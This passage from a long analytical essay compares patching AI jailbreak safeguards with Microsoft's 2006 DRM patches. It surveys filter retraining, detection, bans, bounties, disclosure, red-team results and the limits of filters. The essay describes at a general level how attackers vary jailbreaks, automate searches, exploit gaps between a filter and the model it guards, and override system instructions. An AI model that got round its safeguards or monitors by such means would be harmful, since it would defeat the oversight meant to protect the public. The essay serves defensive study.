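| Comparing meanings | A simple formula that sorts requests by a numerical summary of their content | Also much weaker against altered attacks |
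| Showing the filter examples | The filter's instructions, which include the five most similar known jailbreaks | Held up better against altered attacks than the rules did |
| Adding a protective text | The user's request, to which the system attaches extra wording | Gained little from additional variants |

Retraining the filter on one example from each family reduced the success rate of the original attacks by an average of 99.6% (more than 240-fold) and that of the altered attacks by 93.6% (more than 15-fold).

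Much of this improvement came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the filter on the single example repeated many times, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time. Retraining on the full set of variants lowered the success rate to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

All five methods led to more refusals of harmless requests. Retraining had the smallest effect, partly because the researchers adjusted the filter's threshold to keep refusals near their original level. They took both the harmless training examples and the test requests from WildChat, a public collection of real questions to ChatGPT. They acknowledged that the filter may have become better at recognizing that collection in particular. A company would have to repeat the test on its own traffic.

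### Why altered attacks matter more

The 15-fold figure is the better guide to real use, because people whose attack stops working usually change it. Viodentia needed about five days to get around Microsoft's first patch. A filter that blocks only known attacks protects the company for about as long as an attacker needs to modify one.

Even the 15-fold figure may be optimistic, because Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, without designing them around the new filter's weak points. They warned that attackers who knew how a company generated its variants might be able to exploit that knowledge.

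OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarized OpenAI's safety report on the model, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

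### A commercial version

Unlike the 2024 experiment, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used on a commercial product. The Chinese security company Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update the filter it sells to businesses, a small model that screens requests and answers. The updates cover new jailbreaks and also harmful subjects that the filter's earlier training left out, such as help with gambling.

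Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples. AI models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new subject, the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. For instance, a request for help with gambling might be paired with one for help quitting. A filter that blocked every mention of gambling would get half of such examples wrong.

The system then runs the existing filter on each example eight times. It keeps every example for which the filter's result is ever wrong or uncertain, and discards many of the easy ones. This focuses the training on the filter's mistakes, which include both flagging harmless requests and missing harmful ones. On one unfamiliar style of writing, Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of the harmful requests but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. The update barely changed the first figure and reduced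 the second to under 2%. On gambling, the original filter caught only 43% of harmful requests, and the update raised this to 99%.

Before release, the new filter must have an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may not drop by more than 5 points. The F1 score falls if a filter misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. If the filter scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new examples and tries again. If it fails in any other way, it gets an extra round of training. After a second failure, people take over.

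A typical update takes about 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, 5 to generate training data, 3 to check it and 6 to retrain the filter. Extra training adds about 8 hours. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each update and could manage three or four a month. Between April and June 2026, the new system dealt with 14 of 15 threats. It failed twice on the remaining threat because the models that generate the training data wrote poor examples of that attack.

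Each update starts again from the same base model and trains it on all the examples kept so far. This takes more computation each time, but it preserves what the filter learned from earlier updates, much as a new black box had to carry the customer's old keys. It also lets Sangfor discard a bad update completely. After six updates, the filter's scores had risen slightly on five of six general safety tests and fallen by a quarter of a point on the sixth.

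Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it can't learn from a jailbreak that develops over a long conversation. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat or the time Sangfor spent reviewing the release. But they show that a company can retrain and test a small filter within a day, so noticing the break becomes a larger part of the delay.

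### Noticing that a jailbreak has worked

Peng and colleagues assumed that a company can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, even if it couldn't do so while the model was writing. That is plausible, because a later check can use a slower model or a human reviewer, and can look for patterns across many conversations. But an answer that gets past the first check because it looks harmless may get past the later one too. In the experiment, an AI judge identified the successful attacks, so the defender received the examples without having to look for them.

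A filter can keep up with gradual changes with little human help. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests covering ten months of 2023. They simulated part of this history based on how popular jailbreaks were on a website where users voted for them. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. When the researchers retrained a detector every week, treating its own judgements as correct, it missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. It did as well as a detector that learned from human judgements.

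This worked because each week's jailbreaks resembled the previous week's. When Piet and colleagues tried two entirely different kinds of attack, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that had produced harmful answers. A separate monitor that looked for harmful results, whatever the request looked like, caught 51% and 79%. But it also flagged 1% of harmless requests, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million such requests daily. The researchers therefore suggested using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the filter automatically.

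Another approach is to look for requests unlike anything in the filter's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that recognized 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks this way and, after a median of two updates, blocked all the attacks in the test. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text, it flagged nothing as unusual, so it never adapted. They were testing a competitor to their own system, but the explanation is convincing: a detector that looks for unusual requests will miss a harmful one in plain language.

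Sangfor's system compares the meaning of each conversation with the training data, which helps with new subjects. It groups the least familiar conversations and sends a group to staff once it reaches 30 conversations. This suits a commercial filter, where the same problem comes up many times, but it would be much less useful against one person asking a few dangerous questions about a weapon.

Companies can also look for jailbreaks outside their own traffic. Sangfor's staff collect them from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work by gathering jailbreaks from the web and extracting new attack strategies from research papers. In one test, an uninitialized version of the system detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after processing only about 90 examples.

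### Flags, bans and outside testers

An attacker's failed attempts can set off a classifier often enough for the company to ban the account before any attempt succeeds. By the end of AISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but it concluded that ordinary monitoring would probably flag someone doing the same work and eventually lead to a ban.

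How much a ban hinders an attacker depends on how hard it is to open another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) suggests a way to measure this. The company lets its testers keep working but tells them whenever they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team estimates the penalty by timing how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The result is an estimate of the total effort a real attacker would need.

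Outside testers can find problems before an attacker does. AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week from May to August 2025. AISI looked for weaknesses and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed some problems by changing the product's code, some by correcting how it enforced its rules, and others by training its classifiers further.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more access than an ordinary attacker, including to unreleased safeguards and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, which helped it find weaknesses that outsiders might have missed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, though the effort required varies widely. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much work to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of harmful request.

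### Bounties and reports from users

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. In 2026 OpenAI turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, from $25,000 to $50,000. In Clymer and colleagues' plan for an imaginary AI company, the company would also buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price fell to what a novice attacker, defined as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, might pay. OpenAI's reward is more than any single novice could offer, but a seller might find several buyers or a richer one.

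Reporting jailbreaks can be difficult for outside researchers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For biological, chemical and nuclear subjects, both required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even weaknesses it had already repaired. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has both an interest in better access and direct experience of the process. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to act.

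After the government intervened over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay them.

Other developers offered less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they had such programmes. Google relied on feedback buttons in its products, which let users label an answer unsafe but not explain how they got it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

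Google argued that reporting programmes were a poor fit for jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagreed, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The results of Peng and colleagues support Barton-Cooper and Gleave where a filter only needs better training data. Google's argument is stronger for deeper weaknesses, such as the one that led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers. Even then, the company needs the report to decide which kind of repair to make.

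### When a break stays private

Viodentia posted FairUse4WM publicly, so Microsoft could examine the tool and start fixing the flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak may instead keep it for personal use or sell it. Honest researchers may also not report one, because testing for harmful answers can violate a company's terms of use and they can't be sure of legal protection.

Rapid response can't use a private jailbreak to update the filter unless the company's own monitoring catches it. Retraining a filter on a schedule is a weaker precaution against secret breaks than the monthly replacement in Microsoft's patent. A retrained filter may catch a secret jailbreak that resembles known ones, but Piet and colleagues found that it missed most attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

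Reporting a jailbreak to only one company may also leave others exposed, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the bounty agreements don't clearly allow a researcher who has reported to one company to warn another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for its members to share such information, but the public can't tell how much they use the arrangement.

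Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence, but they suggest that fear of such lawsuits could explain some cases where companies don't acknowledge a jailbreak report. A researcher who gets no reply may then publish the jailbreak to force a fix, and attackers can use it until the company responds.

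Secrecy also affects how urgently a company treats a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale, published in July 2026, rates jailbreaks partly on how easily attackers could obtain them. This score is lowest when a trusted researcher has kept the technique confidential and highest when it is already public. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but the company can't be certain that nobody else has found the same technique. Anthropic can also raise a rating if no quick fix is available.

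### Published repair times

OpenAI says it fixed a security problem in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, within one business day of learning about it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the product in July 2025 and found two flaws that, combined with a way of hijacking the agent, could let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time.

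The attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can fix without retraining a model, so the example may not show how quickly OpenAI can replace a classifier. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had also set up a procedure for patching ChatGPT Agent within hours of finding a vulnerability. That is a target for future repairs, so it isn't directly comparable to the patches Microsoft released on known dates.

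Clymer and colleagues' imaginary company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours with any jailbreaks found through its monitoring, the bounty programme or the internet. Yet in their safety argument, they allow the company a month to notice a growing risk and bring it under control. They chose the month arbitrarily, but the company may need more than a day to find the problem and try more than one remedy. It could also restrict access to the model if the repairs failed.

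Few figures have been published on how long developers take to fix real jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive reports, notify every affected company and publish how many jailbreaks it handles, how serious they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. CERT/CC, a coordination centre based at a US software institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but AI companies can still choose whether to respond.

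## Whether updates can outpace attackers who adapt

A company that can repair a safeguard within a day may still leave it broken for much of the year, depending on how long each repair lasts and how soon the company notices the next break.

### The share of time a safeguard is broken

Let B be the number of days an update holds before someone breaks it, and let R be the number of days from that break until the next update takes effect. R covers detecting the break, repairing it and deploying the repair. If the cycle keeps repeating with the same B and R, attackers have a working break for this share of the time:

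exposed share = R / (B + R)

The table gives three illustrations.

| Illustration | B (days held) | R (days exposed) | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow repair | 5 | 17 | 17 / 22 = 77% |
| Fast repair of a break noticed at once | 30 | 1 | 1 / 31 = 3% |
| Fast repair of a break unnoticed for 60 days | 30 | 61 | 61 / 91 = 67% |

The first row uses figures from September 2006, when Microsoft's August patch had held for about 5 days and the next patch took about 17 days. The other two rows are invented, but a one-day repair is realistic for a small filter, since Sangfor needs about 16 hours to retrain and test one.

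In the third row, the company would lower the exposed share by less than half a percentage point if it repaired the break instantly instead of in a day. Noticing the break after 6 days instead of 60 would lower the share to 19%, so the company would gain far more from better monitoring than from faster engineering. Microsoft was in the opposite position in 2006 because Viodentia published each tool, and Microsoft spent most of the 17 days preparing a repair.

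The exposed share depends only on the ratio of R to B, so a slow company can compensate with updates that last longer. To keep the share at 10%, each update must hold nine times as long as each break lasts. That means 9 days if R is 1 day, but 153 days if R is 17 days.

The formula also assumes that attackers have only one break at a time, but a popular chatbot has many attackers working separately. Suppose ten groups each exploit a different weakness, and each has a working jailbreak 3% of the time, as in the second row. If their timings are independent, at least one group has a working jailbreak about 28% of the time.

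The harm from each day a broken safeguard goes unfixed also depends on what the attacker is trying to do. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems at several stages, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard. Someone directing an AI agent to break into a computer network might need only one such day.

### How much effort a break takes

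Makers of hosted models have more control over R than Microsoft had, because they can withdraw a model even if they can't repair its safeguards. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 abruptly after an order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Microsoft could not have switched off the vulnerable black boxes on its customers' computers.

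Most of the evidence about B comes from expert testers, who record how many hours they need to find a universal jailbreak, not how many days an update lasts. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find might appear on the day of release or a year later, depending on how many capable people look for it. Still, updates should last longer when jailbreaks take more skill and time to find, because fewer people can find them.

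The table lists results from the AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Tested | System | Subject | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | The earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| 2024–2025 | The later system, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Often within hours |

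The two biology results are the best evidence that safeguards have improved. For the earlier system, the testers only had to find and apply an already public weakness. For the later one, they had to develop a new jailbreak, and the AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The institute credits extra layers of safeguards and the companies' efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks quickly, so updating may have made the later system harder to break.

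Progress was much slower elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, gave a figure of 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had concentrated their strongest defences on biology, where it is also easier to block dangerous requests without refusing many useful ones. This is harder with hacking, because people who defend computer systems often need the same help as people who attack them.

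Companies can't rely on smarter models to solve the problem. When the AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The amount of work a company had put into its defences mattered more.

In 2026, AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step tasks carried out by an AI agent, according to The Decoder. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, also describes a jailbreak of OpenAI's newest chatbot that took about six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked because OpenAI had misconfigured it. A company may therefore consider a jailbreak fixed before anyone outside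 has checked.

AISI succeeded in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, even though OpenAI was making improvements in response to its reports. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies gave for non-biological requests in 2025. But the tests covered different requests and the testers had different amounts of help, so the difference doesn't establish a trend.

As in 2025, AISI also had inside information, such as OpenAI's exact policies and immediate notice of which requests the classifiers had flagged. Ordinary attackers would probably need much longer.

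*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organization FAR.AI, estimates what a jailbreak would cost an attacker with little expertise. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into parts, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It estimated that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, or $24 for hacking alone, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

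FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found one in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests. The difference probably comes from AISI's expertise and inside information, and from changes OpenAI made to the safeguards between tests. FAR.AI notes that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. An attacker without expertise would need much more luck or money, though $14,000 is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allowed their novice attacker.

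An attacker can also switch from a well-protected model to a less protected one. If another company offers a similarly capable model whose safeguards anyone can break for $58, one company's updates may protect its own model but do little to prevent the harm.

AISI nevertheless sees value in safeguards that only delay attackers. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability without good protection. If the leading companies can keep attackers from using a dangerous ability until then, hospitals, governments and software makers have time to prepare. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". A safeguard has to hold for most of that time to provide one.

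### Why a patch can leave the weakness in place

Williams-King, Le and colleagues argued in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) that companies were fixing individual jailbreaks but not the weakness behind them. They compared the problem to memory errors in ordinary software. Programs written in older languages such as C can confuse a user's data with the program's own instructions, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades. Programmers kept fixing individual errors, yet this type still made up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The more lasting remedy was to use languages that prevent them.

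A language model has a similar problem because it receives the company's instructions and the user's text as one stream, with no strict boundary between them. A patch may make the model resist one way of exploiting this, but the user can still try many others in ordinary language.

Attackers also have less work to do. They only have to write a new request, and in 2024 even bloggers were maintaining lists of working jailbreaks. Defenders have to develop, train and test a response, which may not work against a different attack. Williams-King and colleagues concluded that defenders can't stay ahead while new attacks take so much less effort than new defences. To change that, defenders have to invest heavily in advance.

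Their most striking example is a short, widely known instruction that, by their account, could override a company's own instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. People openly joked about the trick online, so the delay had little to do with detection. OpenAI needed a better repair, and eventually trained its models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Monitoring matters most when breaks are secret, but it helps little if nobody knows how to fix them.

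Later results suggest that this deeper repair worked quite well. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026 against users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions, the model resisted 99.99% of them. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Anthropic also changed the design of its safeguards, as well as individual filters, because of testing by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI.

OpenAI also tested Astra and its safeguards against earlier hacking jailbreaks and systematic variations on them. None produced a successful attack on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write code that exploits software flaws. If OpenAI had fixed only the exact attacks it had seen, some of the variations should have worked. Four outside companies also failed to find a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

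But OpenAI's automated search for entirely new techniques found more jailbreaks that got a model to help write such code, and OpenAI then added defences against them. Williams-King and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about attacks that resemble known ones, but closer to right about new techniques.

An attacker can also keep trying. In OpenAI's strictest jailbreak tests, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. Astra refused 91.5% of attacks in one set of hacking tests without its outer safeguards. If attempts were independent, a model with that refusal rate would have about a 41% chance (0.915^10) of withstanding ten in a row. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal, but a small failure rate can still give a determined attacker good odds.

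Refusing more requests can make safeguards harder to break, but honest users are then refused more often too. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested Astra with its safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

Williams-King and colleagues favour designing AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety instead. They acknowledge that it is hard to express ideas such as human intentions precisely enough for a proof. Extreme reliability is also expensive in ordinary software. They cite an estimate that NASA spent about $30 million a year to keep a 400,000-line program to 0.01 errors per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in typical professional code. For now, companies have to rely on safeguards they can test but can't prove safe.

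Those tests can give false confidence, because adaptive attackers have defeated defences with strong reported results. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Greg Gluch and colleagues have shown that a filter with fewer computing resources than the model it guards will always have gaps, no matter how many times developers update it. Quanta Magazine reported on their work in December 2025 in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*.

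A company wants its filter to be fast and cheap to run, so the filter does less computation than the model. Suppose the filter can use 100 units of computation on each request and the model can use 10,000. If a request takes 1,000 units to interpret, the model can interpret it but the filter can't.

The researchers used established cryptographic tools to show that harmful requests of this kind exist for any filter design, including filters that reject anything that looks strange. Retraining a filter may therefore close the gaps people have found, but others will remain as long as the filter is weaker than the model.

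The result rests on several assumptions:

- The filter has fewer resources than the model. A company could avoid this by giving both the same resources, but that could roughly double the cost of running the service.
- The filter works from outside, without understanding what happens inside the model.
- The model interprets the request correctly and then answers it. If its refusal training holds, the request can get through the filter and still fail.

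Some newer safeguards don't fit the second assumption. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal state, so it may be able to detect a harmful request after the model has interpreted it. OpenAI introduced similar detectors with GPT-5.6. If one flags that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer for another check. These detectors can make mistakes too, but the argument about external filters doesn't automatically apply to them.

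In October 2025, researchers inspired by this work exploited the gap between model and filter in practice, obtaining forbidden information from DeepSeek, Grok and Google's Gemini. Their method was far simpler than the cryptography in the proof. The AI Security Institute has also warned that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret material that a weaker monitoring model can't. A company that improves its model without improving the monitor may therefore make its safeguards easier to break.

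However, the proof doesn't show how much work it takes to find a gap in a particular system. Anthropic's January 2026 design uses far less compute than the model it guards, yet testers found serious weaknesses in it less often than in an older design that used much more. So compute isn't the only thing that determines how hard a safeguard is to break.

The proof also doesn't limit how quickly a company can notice a jailbreak. A later review can use far more computation on a few suspicious conversations than the model used, so the filter's limit doesn't apply. The proof rules out a filter that holds forever, but it doesn't give a value for B or set a minimum for R in the formula.

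### Automation on both sides

AI can help attackers search for gaps and help defenders find them first. The Star reports that when a chatbot refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, AISI's testers used custom software to send it thousands of questions until it gave them a recipe. People once had to think of each new attempt themselves, so such automation can shorten how long an update remains effective.

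Companies can run such searches before they release a model. OpenAI's search for GPT-5.6 used computing time equivalent to running one A100, a common AI chip, for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so an attacker using the jailbreak would have lost very little of the model's ability. With the early safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before the launch, and the success rate fell to zero.

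R is effectively zero for a break found in this way, since the company repairs it before customers can use the model. But even a search on that scale missed other universal jailbreaks, which AISI's much smaller team kept finding. Human experts apparently try attacks that OpenAI's automated attackers don't, at least when they have inside information about the safeguards.

Two months later, OpenAI reported at least 200,000 hours of automated testing for GPT-6 Astra. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the testing was less thorough, because it covers only part of the work and OpenAI's automated attackers had become more efficient. That improvement also shows how attacks can come to require less effort, since someone outside the company may eventually build similar tools.

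For now, defenders have some advantages in using automation. They can search for jailbreaks in private, read the model's reasoning and see which safeguard stopped each attempt. Attackers have to send requests through the company's servers, so automation that helps them find a jailbreak sooner may also get them banned sooner, unless they spread their attempts over many accounts.

Automation helps a company less if it speeds up repair but not detection. Suppose an update holds for 30 days, and the company takes 6 days to notice the next break and 6 more to repair it. The exposed share is 12 / 42, or 29%. Then suppose AI makes both attackers and engineers four times as fast, but the company still takes 6 days to notice a break. The time an update holds (B) falls to 7.5 days, and the time to notice and repair a break (R) also falls to 7.5, so the exposed share rises to 50%. To get back to 29%,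 the company would have to notice breaks four times as fast too.

OpenAI's results suggest that detection is a weak point in defences against hacking. Its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test, but only 80.6% of the hacking cases. OpenAI found that the system's central model performed about as well as the one it had used with GPT-5.5.

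If the system missed requests at random, an attacker who made three harmful hacking requests would escape notice less than 1% of the time. But a universal jailbreak works repeatedly, so the system may miss all three for the same reason. The same system flags and blocks harmful exchanges, so a jailbreak that gets past it may leave no warning to investigate. OpenAI therefore also reviews accounts for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to combine several software flaws into one attack. This review can catch someone whose individual requests looked harmless, but only after they have made enough requests to form a pattern.

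## Where the comparison with DRM fails

An AI company that reviews accounts for suspicious patterns can watch an attacker at work, whereas Microsoft couldn't see people running FairUse4WM on their own computers. Some other differences between hosted models and copy-protected songs help the attacker.

### Where the protection runs

The biggest advantage AI companies have over Microsoft is that they can change a hosted model's safeguards without asking anyone, because the safeguards stay on their own servers. Windows Media DRM had to hide its key on the attacker's computer, and Microsoft needed each customer's consent for a security upgrade. Schneier mocked the idea that a customer might think, "I must install a patch so I can't do that anymore." Chatbot users can't keep an old classifier once the company replaces it.

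People attacking DRM wanted the hidden key because it unlocked the song. A chatbot already sends answers to its users, so an attacker who wants an answer doesn't need to find or copy the safeguards if they can word a request that gets past them.

Attackers can also practise where the company can't see them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The company might then see only the finished jailbreak, not the failed attempts that would normally get an account banned.

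The advantage also depends on keeping the model's parameters secret. A thief who copied them could strip out the safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

Finally, some customers dislike forced updates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, counts it as a benefit of open-weight models that their providers can't change them once they are in use. A business that has tested its software with one version of a model may not want that version replaced. If it chooses an open model for that reason, it also gives up automatic repairs to the safeguards.

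### What the protection has to decide

A DRM component makes checks that have definite answers, such as whether the computer has a licence for the song, whether the licence has expired, and whether the security version is at least 2.8.

An AI safeguard has to judge whether an answer would be harmful, which depends on who is asking and why. The same explanation of how a toxin affects the body could help a nursing student or a poisoner. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study of safeguards for open models, notes that drawing a line between harmful and harmless answers usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. If a company tightens its filter to cover them, it turns away more nursing students. This favours attackers, who can present a harmful request as a legitimate one, over honest users.

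DRM had a similar problem, but its designers mostly ignored it. Under the fair use doctrine, US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying. A licence server couldn't determine why someone was copying, so the software blocked lawful and unlawful copying alike. The name FairUse4WM alludes to this problem. Microsoft could ignore it because its most important customers were the record companies and film studios, whereas the people an AI company wrongly refuses are often its paying customers.

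Looser limits for vetted users make the decision easier because the company judges each person once instead of judging every request, much as a licence allows one computer to play a song. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest going further. A company could train a model without dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when helping trusted users. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would get less from it, because it would not have learned the material. Like other account limits, this would still depend on vetting people correctly.

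### How much one success is worth

A buyer who removes the protection from a song has a complete copy and never has to remove it again. By the Darknet paper's reasoning, that one copy can supply everyone else. A jailbreak usually gets one answer at a time, and the answer may be vague or wrong. Someone with a long project needs many good answers, and each request gives the AI company another chance to notice, so this difference favours the company.

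Even an answer that looks harmful may be useless. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered open-weight models to weaken their refusals, then measured how fully the models complied with harmful requests and how well they did on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. With no limit on lost ability, some models looked dangerous on the first measure but might no longer have been capable enough to give practical help. For their main results, the researchers therefore allowed a model's score on the general test to drop by no more than 10%. A count of jailbreaks that ignores the quality of the answers can exaggerate the danger in the same way.

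But some AI answers are complete files that anyone who has them can copy, like a song. One example is an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The model used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to write working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

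Such an exploit stops working on a computer once the user installs the fix, but a song with its DRM removed keeps playing. Dangerous knowledge about biology is more like the song, since no update can make it stop working. An AI company may have many chances to interrupt a long weapons project, but it can't take back an answer that supplies the last missing step.

### How many failures the defender can afford

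Record companies and film studios could tolerate leaks, so copy protection could be worth having if it stopped most people from copying. Record companies insisted on DRM for downloads while they were selling billions of unprotected songs on CD, and film studios prospered for years after the DVD's protection was permanently broken.

The difference between DRM and AI safeguards that most favours the attacker is how much harm a single success can do. Suppose a protection stops 99.99% of attempts and 10,000 people try to get past it. On average one succeeds, and the chance that at least one does is 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). One person copying a song loses the label perhaps one sale, while one person getting help with a weapon could lead to thousands of deaths. The number of attempts is invented, but the example shows how a failure rate that is negligible for a record company could be unacceptable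 for an AI company.

An attacker who jailbreaks a model still needs materials, equipment and skill to make a weapon, and others may restrict access to these. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes a society's ability to withstand harm in its estimate of how much risk a model poses. One example it gives is a rule requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what their customers order.

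If such barriers stopped 99% of the people who got past the AI safeguard, the 63% chance in the example would fall to about 1%. That assumes the barriers fail independently, which is optimistic because someone who can defeat the safeguard may also be better than average at the remaining steps.

A record company that would accept no leaks would have had to stop selling music, but an AI company can stop offering help with one subject and still sell everything else. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Fable 5, which at launch sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model.

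### Who makes a company patch

Schneier used FairUse4WM to argue that companies patch quickly when delay costs them money. Since 2003, Microsoft had released its ordinary security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, so users could spend up to a month exposed to a known flaw. FairUse4WM put no Windows user in danger, yet Microsoft patched its DRM three days after Engadget reported the break.

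Schneier's explanation was that the break threatened Microsoft's relations with the major record labels, while attacks on its customers' computers cost the company very little. He thought users would get nothing better than monthly updates unless regulation, legal liability or similar pressure made unpatched software expensive for its seller.

Schneier's comparison was somewhat unfair to the monthly schedule. As he acknowledged, the schedule let Microsoft test updates together and made them more reliable. A reader who handled patches for a business replied that the earlier, irregular releases had been much harder to manage. To release the DRM patch quickly, Microsoft also left the security version unchanged and didn't cover every customer. But it accepted those shortcomings for the sake of its partners, which supports Schneier's main point.

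AI companies have no close equivalent of the record labels to press them for repairs. The people a jailbreak might harm usually have no contract with the company and may never have used its product. The person who found the jailbreak may not complain about it, and honest users mostly notice the stricter filter that follows. In this respect, a jailbreak is more like an ordinary Windows flaw than a break in DRM, and the weaker pressure to repair it favours the attacker.

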